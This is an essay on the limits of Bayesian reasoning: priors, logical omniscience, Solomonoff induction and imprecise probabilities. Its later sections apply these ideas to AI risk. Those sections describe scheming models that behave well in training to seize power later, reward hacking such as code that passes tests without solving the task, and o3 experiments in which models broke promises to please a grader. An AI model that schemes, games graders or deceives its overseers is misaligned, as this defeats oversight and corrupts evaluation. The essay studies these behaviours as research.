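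Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein learned a logical fact in 1915. Einstein already knew how Mercury moved, and he discovered by calculation that his new theory implied this motion. This account fits the history better. But an ideal Bayesian would have seen everything the theory implied as soon as it considered the theory, so Garber's answer applies only to reasoners who fall short of the ideal.

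Ngo jokes about this in *Against strong bayesianism*. A literal-minded student has noticed that much good reasoning looks Bayesian, but she refuses to count this in favour of Bayesianism because ideal Bayesians don't update on old evidence. Her teacher replies that ignoring old evidence makes sense only for someone who has already worked out all its consequences, which no human has done.

### Guessing and criticizing

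Critical rationalists think that inventing theories matters far more than assigning probabilities to them. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a general theory but can never show that it is true or even probable. He thought knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try hard to find fault with them. The physicist David Deutsch has developed this view in popular books, and Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, have defended it against rationalists and effective altruists.

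The theories "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are black until 2030 and white afterwards" both imply that every raven seen so far is black. Seeing black ravens therefore doesn't change the odds between the two theories. A Bayesian who prefers the first theory must have preferred it before seeing any ravens. Critical rationalists say that people reject the second theory because it doesn't explain why ravens would change colour.

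Masrani researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and does not object to Bayesian statistics. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he objects to credences that no data or simulations constrain. He recommends making decisions by thinking of possible actions, arguing for each, inviting as much criticism as the decision deserves, and choosing the action that best withstands it. When a friend was wondering whether to quit a job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking a leave of absence, options that would have been left out of a comparison of the expected values of quitting and staying.

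Critical rationalists can take fears about AI seriously. Masrani says he first decided to do nothing about the risk, then changed his mind because Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticized that decision.

Alexander argued that people who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. He imagined NASA telling the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no statistical model of alien visits but would still alert the military rather than banana plantations. Alexander inferred that the president must think the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president would think of several actions, reject the silly ones because they wouldn't accomplish anything, and ask advisers to criticize the rest.

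Masrani's account may well be closer to how a president thinks, but it still involves weighing possibilities. Alerting the plantations would accomplish something if the aliens wanted bananas, so the criticism is good only because that is so unlikely.

Deciding whether an observation refutes a theory also involves weighing how plausible each is. In 2011 physicists working on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, which Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't allow. Most physicists suspected a fault in the equipment, and the OPERA team later found a badly connected cable. A Bayesian can explain why physicists were right to be suspicious before anyone found the cable, because relativity had passed many tests and complicated equipment often goes wrong. A critical rationalist can say that the physicists were criticizing the measurement, but has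 to explain why they were justified in expecting that criticism to succeed.

The same difficulty arises when someone has to act on a theory. An engineer designing a bridge wants a theory that will still work after the bridge opens. If surviving past criticism gives the engineer no reason to expect this, a well-tested theory is no safer than an untested one. If it does, it justifies something very like a higher credence in the well-tested theory, though not necessarily a precise number. Some of Popper's followers reply that relying on the best-tested theory is reasonable because there is nothing better. The engineer can use that reply to choose a theory, but not to decide how large a safety margin to leave. Masrani himself accepts expected-value calculations as one kind of criticism, useful where the possible outcomes are clear and people can repeat the trial many times.

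### Testing the whole list

Gelman and Shalizi agree with Popper that testing is important. They use Bayes's rule to fit a model to data, then other methods to check whether the model is any good. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism".

Edwards's experiment with poker chips can illustrate why the second step matters. His subjects knew that the chips came from a bag that was either 70% red or 30% red. Suppose the experimenter secretly uses a third bag, half red and half blue, and draws 55 red chips and 45 blue ones. The ten extra red chips multiply the odds on the mostly red bag by (7/3)¹⁰, so Bayes's rule gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of that bag, even though it isn't being used. More draws don't solve the problem, because the odds can swing to overwhelming support for the mostly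 blue bag and back as the totals of red and blue chips drift. Gelman and Shalizi describe a general hazard: when the truth is not on the list, the posterior tends to concentrate on the closest approximation, and if several are equally close it can alternate between them for ever.

A simulation would expose the mistake. If someone used a computer to repeatedly draw 100 chips from a mostly red bag, only about one run in a thousand would contain 55 red chips or fewer. A result that rare strongly suggests that the list is wrong, even if nobody has thought of the third bag.

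Gelman and his colleagues used checks of this kind to study how income affects voting in the United States. They first assumed that the effect was the same in every state:

log odds of voting Republican = a + b × income group

The number a was different for each state, because some states lean Republican, but b was the same for all. Graphs of the survey data didn't match the fitted curves, so the researchers let b vary between states as well. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the improved model failed too, so they expanded it again. Bayesian methods helped them make estimates for states where the survey had reached few people. But they never calculated the probability that any of the models was true, because they were sure that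 all of them were false.

A strong Bayesian can reply that anyone willing to consider a third bag should have put it on the list. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every model that might be right, or use such a list if they had it. A harder objection to answer is that a surprising result alone is no reason to abandon a model, because rare things happen. Someone who gives up on the two bags after seeing 55 red chips probably suspects that another explanation would make the result less surprising, and this suspicion resembles a credence in "something else". Gelman and Shalizi can say that they are looking for where the model goes wrong so that they can improve it, not deciding whether to believe it. They cite Jaynes, who also thought that people may learn most when a model fails.

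These checks need data that could contradict the model. Polls and poker chips provide plenty of such data, but a model of machines that don't exist yet may make few predictions that anyone can check today.

### How hypotheses come to mind

Gelman saw from his graphs that he needed a new model, but he still had to think of one. Psychologists have studied how people do this. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that people can come close to the Bayesian answer when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves.

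They propose that people search step by step. A person starts with a hypothesis that the question suggests and then considers a similar one. If the new hypothesis is more probable, the person moves to it. If it is less probable, the chance of moving equals the ratio of the two probabilities, which is one in two for a hypothesis half as probable. The person only needs to judge how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other. If the search runs long enough, the share of time spent on each hypothesis will match its posterior probability.

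People usually stop much earlier, so their starting point affects their answer. Suppose someone knows that a photograph shows a table and has to judge how likely it is to also show something beginning with C. Asking about "a chair, a computer or anything else beginning with C" starts the search among likely objects and raises the estimate. Asking about "a cow, a cannon or anything else beginning with C" starts it among unlikely ones and lowers the estimate, even though every version of the question covers the same set of objects. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects with one kind of experiment.

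This matters for how much probability people leave for possibilities they haven't considered. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which people read about patients and estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of any other diagnosis. Their estimates added up to more than 100%, and by a wider margin when the survey listed some of the other diagnoses separately. People seem to give "something else" less probability than they would give the possibilities it includes if those were listed separately. The astronomer's 10% may have been too low for the same reason.

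The theory of step-by-step search explains which of the available hypotheses people think of. It doesn't explain as well where entirely new ones come from, because the researchers have to specify the whole range of hypotheses in advance. Chairs and cannons are familiar objects, but in 1859 nobody had the idea that matter bends space and time. Dasgupta and colleagues mention evidence that people can build new hypotheses by combining simple rules, which may be part of the answer.

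### Knowing every consequence

Even with a complete list of hypotheses, a Bayesian must also know what each one implies. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from any statement, so it follows from "1 + 1 = 2". An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

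*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked it out would sensibly put the probability at about 10%, but an ideal Bayesian must say either 0 or 1. The Dutch book argument supports the ideal Bayesian's answer, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who says 10%.

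Another of their examples is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, and Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture. An ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from Zhang's proof, because it would already have known everything mathematicians can prove. Probability theory doesn't specify how much more confident a human should have become.

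An obvious repair is to require people to respect an implication only once somebody has proved it. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967. It removes the impossible demand but leaves open how to set credences before there is a proof, which is when mathematicians most need them.

### A market in theorems

The betting market that Ngo compared to science comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the statement. Every day a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems. The traders are computer programs that must run in polynomial time, meaning that their daily running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

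A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is any reasoner whose prices no trader with limited computing time can exploit. This is a weaker form of the Dutch book condition, which protects a reasoner against bookmakers with any amount of computing time.

The definition implies that every price must eventually settle down, because if the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, since a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same argument for any pattern that a program can identify efficiently. If the prices never came to reflect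 the pattern, a trader could use it to exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave a procedure for computing such prices. It combines the traders into a single fund, adding one each day. It caps each trader's losses and gives less money to those that join later. On day n, it searches for prices at which the fund cannot gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These daily limits add up to no more than a dollar, so the fund can never make more than that in total. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the fund would too, so no trader can.

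The guarantees hold only in the limit. The prices could be nonsense for the first million days and still meet the definition, as long as they were sensible afterwards. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave deadlines by which the price of any provable statement would pass 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. The price of an unprovable statement always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. We could then use the formula to determine whether any given statement was provable, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general.

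Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time and doesn't select which questions to work on. They did show that uncertainty about logic can obey a coherent standard. But their guarantee is about the distant future, so it doesn't help a person decide this week how far to trust a long argument.

### Savage's small worlds

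The statistician Leonard Savage gave Bayesian decision theory its classic form in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. In principle, his theory requires a person to choose a single plan for a whole lifetime, after considering every possible state of the world. Savage thought that this was ridiculous if taken literally, and that people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He meant the theory for what he called small worlds, simplified problems in which a person can list the possible states and the consequences of each action.

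The mammogram example is a small world because it has only two hypotheses, and researchers can measure how often the test gives each result. Savage admitted he had no rule for deciding when a small world was a good enough picture of the large one, and left this to judgment and experience. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that he and the other founders of Bayesian decision theory intended the theory for anything bigger than small worlds.

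Later Bayesians can extend the theory beyond where Savage took it, as physicists have often done with successful equations, but they need to justify the extension separately because they can't cite his authority for it. Predicting what advanced machines will do is a large-world problem, since nobody can list all the possible machines or all the ways people might respond to them.

### Is a distant ideal any use?

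Ngo's objection to strong Bayesianism, that an ideal Bayesian may be a different kind of thing from a thinker, applies to AI as well as to people. In the comments on his essay, he said he was also criticizing AI safety researchers who rely on mathematical models of near-perfect reasoning. He compared their study of real agents as "boundedly rational" to studying infinitely large animals to learn about "boundedly sized" ones. He also saw no reason to build an AI with an explicit list of preferences and probabilities just because an ideal Bayesian would have one. He warned that without a well-tested theory of intelligence, people can easily overrate the mathematics they have, because proofs look like progress.

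One reader replied sarcastically that scientists should then give up thermodynamics too, since it describes the limit of infinitely many particles. Computer scientists would have to stop comparing programs by how their running times grow on enormous inputs, and nobody could approximate a curve with a straight line. Ngo granted that comparing running times was an interesting case, because it had worked better than anyone had reason to expect. Another reader concluded that each new use of an ideal must be separately shown to work. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in theory are impractical for the matrices people use.

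Another commenter, who studied conflicts between AI systems, said that you can't analyse bargaining or signalling without modelling the parties as having beliefs and preferences. This is a good defence of Bayesian models for particular questions, but it doesn't support the broader claim that reasoning succeeds because it resembles the ideal.

*On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, reaches a similar compromise. One participant compares Bayesianism to Newton's mechanics, which works well within a limited range. The other considers it the best possible method for a reasoner without limits, and would ask how real reasoners can get its benefits with less computation. They agree that it strictly applies only where computation is unlimited, and that people need theories about algorithms that can actually run. They also consider logical induction closer to frequentism, because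 it makes many strategies compete without requiring any of them to be rational. But the defender of Bayesianism insists that some theory is necessary, because developers who simply try out AI systems and keep the ones that do well might keep one that behaves during testing and tries to take over afterwards.

The defence from physics and engineering is strongest where people can work out how far the ideal is from the real case. Someone who replaces the sine of a small angle with the angle itself, in radians, can calculate that the error is about 0.17% at 0.1 radians and even less for smaller angles. A person with two or three hypotheses can't calculate how far their credences are from those of a reasoner who has considered every hypothesis, because the gap depends on the hypotheses that are missing. For the astronomer wondering about Mercury, the gap could have been between a 79% chance of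 finding a planet and an 18% chance.

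## Choosing a starting probability

The astronomer gave the undiscovered planet a 60% chance of existing, but a colleague could have given it 20%. Bayes's rule determines how much each should change their estimate when evidence comes in, but not what estimate they should start with.

Sometimes the starting probability hardly matters. Suppose Dora and Felix wonder whether an old painting is a forgery. Dora trusts the dealer and starts at 1%, while Felix doesn't and starts at 50%. A critic then says the brushwork looks wrong, which is three times as probable if the painting is a forgery as if it is genuine. Later a laboratory finds a pigment that nobody made until a century after the painter's death, which is 10,000 times as probable if the painting is a forgery.

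| | Dora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 50% |
| After the critic's remark | 2.9% | 75% |
| After the laboratory's report | 99.7% | 99.997% |

Dora might still buy the painting after the critic's remark, though Felix would not, and neither would buy it after the laboratory's report. Felix's odds are always 99 times Dora's, because both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratios. Early on, this puts Dora at 2.9% and Felix at 75%, but by the end they are at 99.7% and 99.997%.

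In the mammogram example, researchers could get the prior by counting how many women have breast cancer. For questions with no obvious cases to count, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed general rules.

### Equal chances for every possibility

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of n possibilities should give each a probability of 1/n. This works for dice. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that the principle can give conflicting probabilities when the possibilities can be described in more than one way.

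A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the area of a face can be up to 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm side has a face of 1 cm², so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. The volume can be up to 8 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The question is about the same cubes each time, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer length, area or volume.

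E. T. Jaynes thought a prior should stay the same under any change of description that leaves the problem unchanged. For sizes, this suggests giving the same probability to every doubling. If a cube's side is between 1 and 100 cm, half the probability then falls below 10 cm. Applying the same rule to face areas, which range from 1 to 10,000 cm², puts half the probability below 100 cm², the face area of a 10 cm cube. Volumes give the same answer. But the method needs a smallest cube, because a range that goes down to zero contains infinitely many halvings, and probability can't be divided equally among them. It also gives a different answer if each cube is described by how far it falls short of the largest one, so a person still has to judge which descriptions are natural.

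### Shorter programs

Rationalists often point to a rule that Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, developed in the early 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs predictions. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of

2^(−ℓ)

so making a program one bit shorter doubles its weight. This turns the old advice to prefer simple theories into a formula. It also gives a Bayesian a reason to prefer "all ravens are black" to "all ravens are black until 2030 and white afterwards". If the extra instructions about 2030 take 20 bits, the more complicated theory starts out about a million times less probable.

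But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a single short command for "black until 2030 and white afterwards", in which plain "black" might need the extra instructions. Mathematicians have proved that this effect is limited. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so if the interpreter is c bits long, switching languages changes a weight by a factor of at most 2^c. If c is 1,000, however, 2^c has 302 digits.

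Enough data can overcome even starting odds of 2^1000 to 1 against a hypothesis. If one hypothesis predicts every bit correctly with certainty and its rival gives each bit a 50% chance, each bit doubles the odds in favor of the first, and 1,000 bits cancel the disadvantage. A person judging a new technology from a few ambiguous facts has far less relevant evidence than that.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly either. Doing so would mean finding every program that outputs the observed data, but some programs never finish, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can get closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it has come.

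### When evidence brings people together

Several theorems describe how people with different priors come to agree. For example, Dora and Felix might each estimate the chance that a coin lands heads. Dora starts as if she had seen one head and one tail, and Felix starts as if he had seen 50 of each. After ten tosses with eight heads, she puts the chance of another head at 75% and he puts it at 53%. After 10,000 tosses with 8,000 heads, their estimates are 80.0% and 79.7%.

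Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, if enough data can tell the hypotheses apart, a Bayesian should be certain that the posterior will eventually settle on the true one. This certainty comes from the Bayesian's own prior, so the theorem guarantees nothing if that prior leaves out the truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people seeing the same data should expect their predictions to converge, as long as they agree beforehand about which events have zero probability.

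Even a prior that allows for the truth does not always lead a person to it. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that, when an observation can take infinitely many values, a person can give some probability to every region around the truth and still converge on something false. The theorems also guarantee agreement only in the long run.

People must also agree on what the evidence means. Suppose one person thinks an AI model is honest, and another suspects it is only pretending to be until it can seize power. The model passes a thousand safety tests. If a competent pretender would pass them as often as an honest model, the likelihood ratio for each result is 1, and neither person's probability changes.

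### Using a range instead of a number

Some philosophers conclude that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single credence. Jesse Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives the example of a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton thinks this shows they already accept that beliefs can be imprecise, so the only question left is how imprecise. A defender of exact credences can reply that the last digits are too small to matter and too hard to work out, as with a person's height to the nearest micrometre.

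Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions that affect the distant future, makes a stronger claim in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He argues that people sometimes have no good reason to call one of two outcomes more likely, or to call them equally likely, and should then suspend judgment. He represents their beliefs with a set of probability distributions and updates each one by Bayes's rule. One outcome is more likely than another only if every distribution in the set gives it a higher probability. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution, a condition called maximality.

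His main example is whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up. It might also come too early to help, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Suppose someone's credence that the campaign would help ranges from 20% to 70%, and that the good it would do if it helped equals the harm it would do if it didn't. Campaigning then has a positive expected value only at credences above 50%, so maximality permits both campaigning and doing nothing.

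Now suppose slightly favourable evidence arrives, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter for a pause growing from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Someone who had put the chance at exactly 50% would move to 52% and support the campaign. The range becomes 22% to 72%, which still permits either choice. So research that settles only some of the uncertainties may not help with the decision if the rest keep the range on both sides of 50%.

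When the range is this wide, DiGiovanni recommends choosing on other grounds. On many moral views, people should end cruelty that is happening now, which he takes as a reason to work against factory farming. Rules against lying or breaking promises also deserve more weight if nobody can show that violating these rules would do great good. He suggests thinking harder about how to decide in such situations and considering alternatives to maximality, such as hedging.

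An obvious objection is that the view permits too much. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this with two bets. The first loses $10 if some statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of them, since the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may turn down the first bet and then the second, and so miss the guaranteed $5. A person who knows about both bets in advance can avoid this by comparing whole plans, because taking both beats refusing both whatever the statement's probability, but people seldom know in advance what bets they will face.

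DiGiovanni accepts that maximality permits a very wide range of actions. He blames this on trying to judge an action by all its effects on everyone for ever, and says we shouldn't invent more precise beliefs just to avoid an awkward conclusion about what to do. That is a fair point about beliefs, but it gives little help to an official who must decide on a pause and mainly wants to know whether the pause would work.

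The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni agrees but thinks a range is less arbitrary overall. Allowing every credence between 0 and 1 avoids choosing the ends but makes learning impossible. Some credences in the set start so close to 0, and others so close to 1, that the range still runs from near 0 to near 1 whatever the evidence. One reader on the EA Forum objected that, despite repeated promises, the essay contains no argument against precise credences.

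DiGiovanni argues that the success of precise forecasts in geopolitics leaves open how precise people should be on very different questions. For everyday choices, it rarely matters whether people use a single number or a range. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 60% and 80% would take an umbrella at either figure.

### Counting the goals an AI might have

The prior matters a great deal in one of the best-known arguments about AI. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training because this will help it or other AIs gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would be a schemer if it were somewhat more capable than people, pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation, and was trained on varied, lengthy tasks by the standard methods of the time.

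The counting argument is one reason for such worries. A model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, such as completing the tasks it receives. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because a model that wants to make paper clips or prove theorems has a reason to play along until it has power. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, though he called it "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it.

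Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits the training data can give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so nearly all functions that fit the data get almost every new sum wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should memorise the examples and fail on everything else, but in a real experiment of this kind the network generalised to new sums.

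Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% right on new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right. It avoided the bad solutions even though they were often close to the good one.

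Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference. Like the cubes, a model's possible futures have no single correct description. Counting goals gives one probability, counting behaviours gives another, and counting only "it schemes" and "it doesn't" gives 50%. A defender could say that goals are the right thing to count because they cause behaviour, but Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal and could just as easily hold another. They think a model learns many context-dependent habits, which people summarise as its "goal".

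Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected to what the parody counts. He would count programs and give more weight to short ones, much as Solomonoff did. Memorising 992 sums at about 14 bits each takes about 14,000 bits, while instructions for addition can be far shorter. His method therefore correctly favours a network that learns to add. It could still favour schemers, since a simple goal and a general ability to plan might take fewer bits to specify than an accurate description of what people want.

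The dispute then depends on what is simple for a neural network, which again raises the problem of choosing a language. Belrose and Pope had already objected that "simplicity" is ambiguous. They also cited evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer has to switch from obedience to rebellion when it sees a subtle sign that it could succeed, so a small change in its input must produce a large change in its output.

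The parody refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit the data as equally likely, but it is weaker evidence that training won't produce schemers. Researchers can catch a network that has only memorised its examples by giving it new ones. A schemer would pass that test because it can do the tasks and has a motive to look good. The fact that networks generalise well is therefore little evidence about whether training produces schemers. Other readers pointed out that engineers have spent years learning to prevent this failure to generalise, called overfitting, but have no such experience with scheming.

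### Measuring what training favours

Researchers can now get some evidence about this by studying training. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automatic, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Any schemer that protects its goals by pleasing its graders in training is also reward-seeking.

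Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. If the model decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. Its motive is hard to detect because it behaves exactly as the designers wanted.

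*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the motives. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that tries to satisfy the grader should break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing.

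Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise for the earlier version and multiplied them by almost 70 for the later one. Tests on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend on average.

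To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of another model to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. In the o3 results, both sets of documents made the earlier version break far fewer promises, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. That makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it matters less for the gap between the two o3 copies.

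The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original experiment in too many ways for this comparison to show why.

Other researchers are trying to predict such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test their explanations of these changes, because those explanations have mostly been qualitative.

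An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI can learn a separate trick for each task, or it can learn to predict what the grader will reward. On a single task, the trick may prevail because it is quick to learn. With many tasks, practice at predicting what graders will reward on one task also helps on the others, while a trick for one task may be useless elsewhere. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough. This result depends on assumptions that nobody had yet tested, such as that thinking about the grader improves scores on average and that this skill carries over to other tasks at least as well as the tricks do. One reader also noted that the toy model includes no penalty for learning either skill.

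Starting rates play a part in these theories much as priors do in Bayes's rule, except that researchers can measure them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 training runs, found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its frequency afterwards, but that large changes were possible. Predictions improved when they also took into account how much reward the behaviour earned compared with the alternatives. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight according to

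gain = learning constant × share of attempts that show it × its average advantage

For the same average advantage, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gets a fiftieth of the reinforcement of one that appears in 50%. Bayes's rule does not penalise rarity in this way, because a given likelihood ratio multiplies any starting odds by the same factor.

None of this measures scheming yet. In the o3 experiment, a model that wants high scores for their own sake and a schemer that wants them as a means to power would both follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour the model that wants high scores for their own sake. A schemer must also work out that pleasing the grader serves its long-term goal, and that extra reasoning may gradually disappear if it never changes what the schemer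 does in training. But a model that starts from a long-term goal would use that reasoning whenever it decided to please the grader, so training might preserve it.

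## Long arguments about AI that cannot yet be tested

Researchers can experiment on o3 and Olmo 3, but not yet on a machine that could seize power. People who expect such a machine to be deadly argue from what they know about goals, training and intelligence, often in many steps. Yudkowsky defended this kind of reasoning long before there were language models to test, in essays on why a good Bayesian doesn't always have to wait for experiments.

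### Science or Bayes

One of his examples comes from quantum physics. The equations describe a particle as being in several states at once, but anyone who measures it finds only one. On the traditional Copenhagen view, the other possibilities vanish when someone makes a measurement. On the many-worlds view, every result happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and people in one branch can't see the others. Both views predict the same result for every experiment anyone has been able to do.

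Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, says that science and probability theory lead to different conclusions about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The rules of science require a new theory to make a new prediction and pass the test, which many-worlds hasn't done. Solomonoff's rule gives more credence to the theory with the shorter program, and a program for many-worlds can leave out the instructions for making possibilities vanish. Yudkowsky considers the question settled. He says scientists adopted the stricter rule because people had gone wrong for centuries by relying on what seemed reasonable, and because anyone could add angels to elegant theories if these were accepted without tests.

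The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010) replied in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* that both views fit the data equally well, so no evidence can shift the probabilities, and that simple, beautiful theories have often turned out to be wrong. One of his readers added that many-worlds still has to explain why some results are more frequent than others. If that takes an extra rule, it is less obvious which program is shorter. In a survey that *Nature* published in 2025, 36% of responding researchers favoured the Copenhagen view and 15% favoured many-worlds. Yudkowsky may be right, but this example can't show that his method finds the truth, because nobody knows the answer.

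His other example does have a known answer. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if observations of the 1919 eclipse contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). Picking out one theory from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that wrong theories pass only one time in a million would still leave about 100 candidates. Einstein did find the right equations, so he must have had enough evidence to single them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he was probably entitled to be nearly certain.

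This argument starts from the fact that Einstein was right. Suppose that 100 physicists each champion a different one of the 100 remaining candidates. One of them will be right, with no better evidence than the other 99, and people will remember that one. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), warning that history books record the winners. He answers that there are too many possible theories for luck to be the whole explanation, and that Einstein was right several times in a row. A commenter on the essay asked what share of the people who had used Einstein's method were right, and suggested Marx and Freud as two who weren't.

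Einstein's own record also has more mistakes in it than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein completed years of armchair reasoning without a mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct it. But in 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the amount he later settled on. German astronomers went to Crimea in 1914 to test this, but war broke out and the Russians detained them. An earlier version of general relativity failed to account for Mercury's orbit, which was one reason he turned against it. In 1936 he and Nathan Rosen concluded that gravitational waves don't exist, and a referee pointed out the error. Einstein still narrowed a vast range of theories to a few with remarkably little data, but he needed facts to choose among those few.

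Yudkowsky advises people not to rely on such reasoning unless experiments are too costly or too dangerous. He thinks AI is such a case, since the decisive experiment might kill everyone. But Einstein could check each draft of his theory against falling bodies, the conservation of energy and everything else physicists already knew. Anyone predicting a superintelligent machine's goals has far fewer established laws to check against.

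### Multiplying the steps

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, has complained that people who fear AI add one doubtful assumption to another until they are far from anything anyone has experienced. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link".

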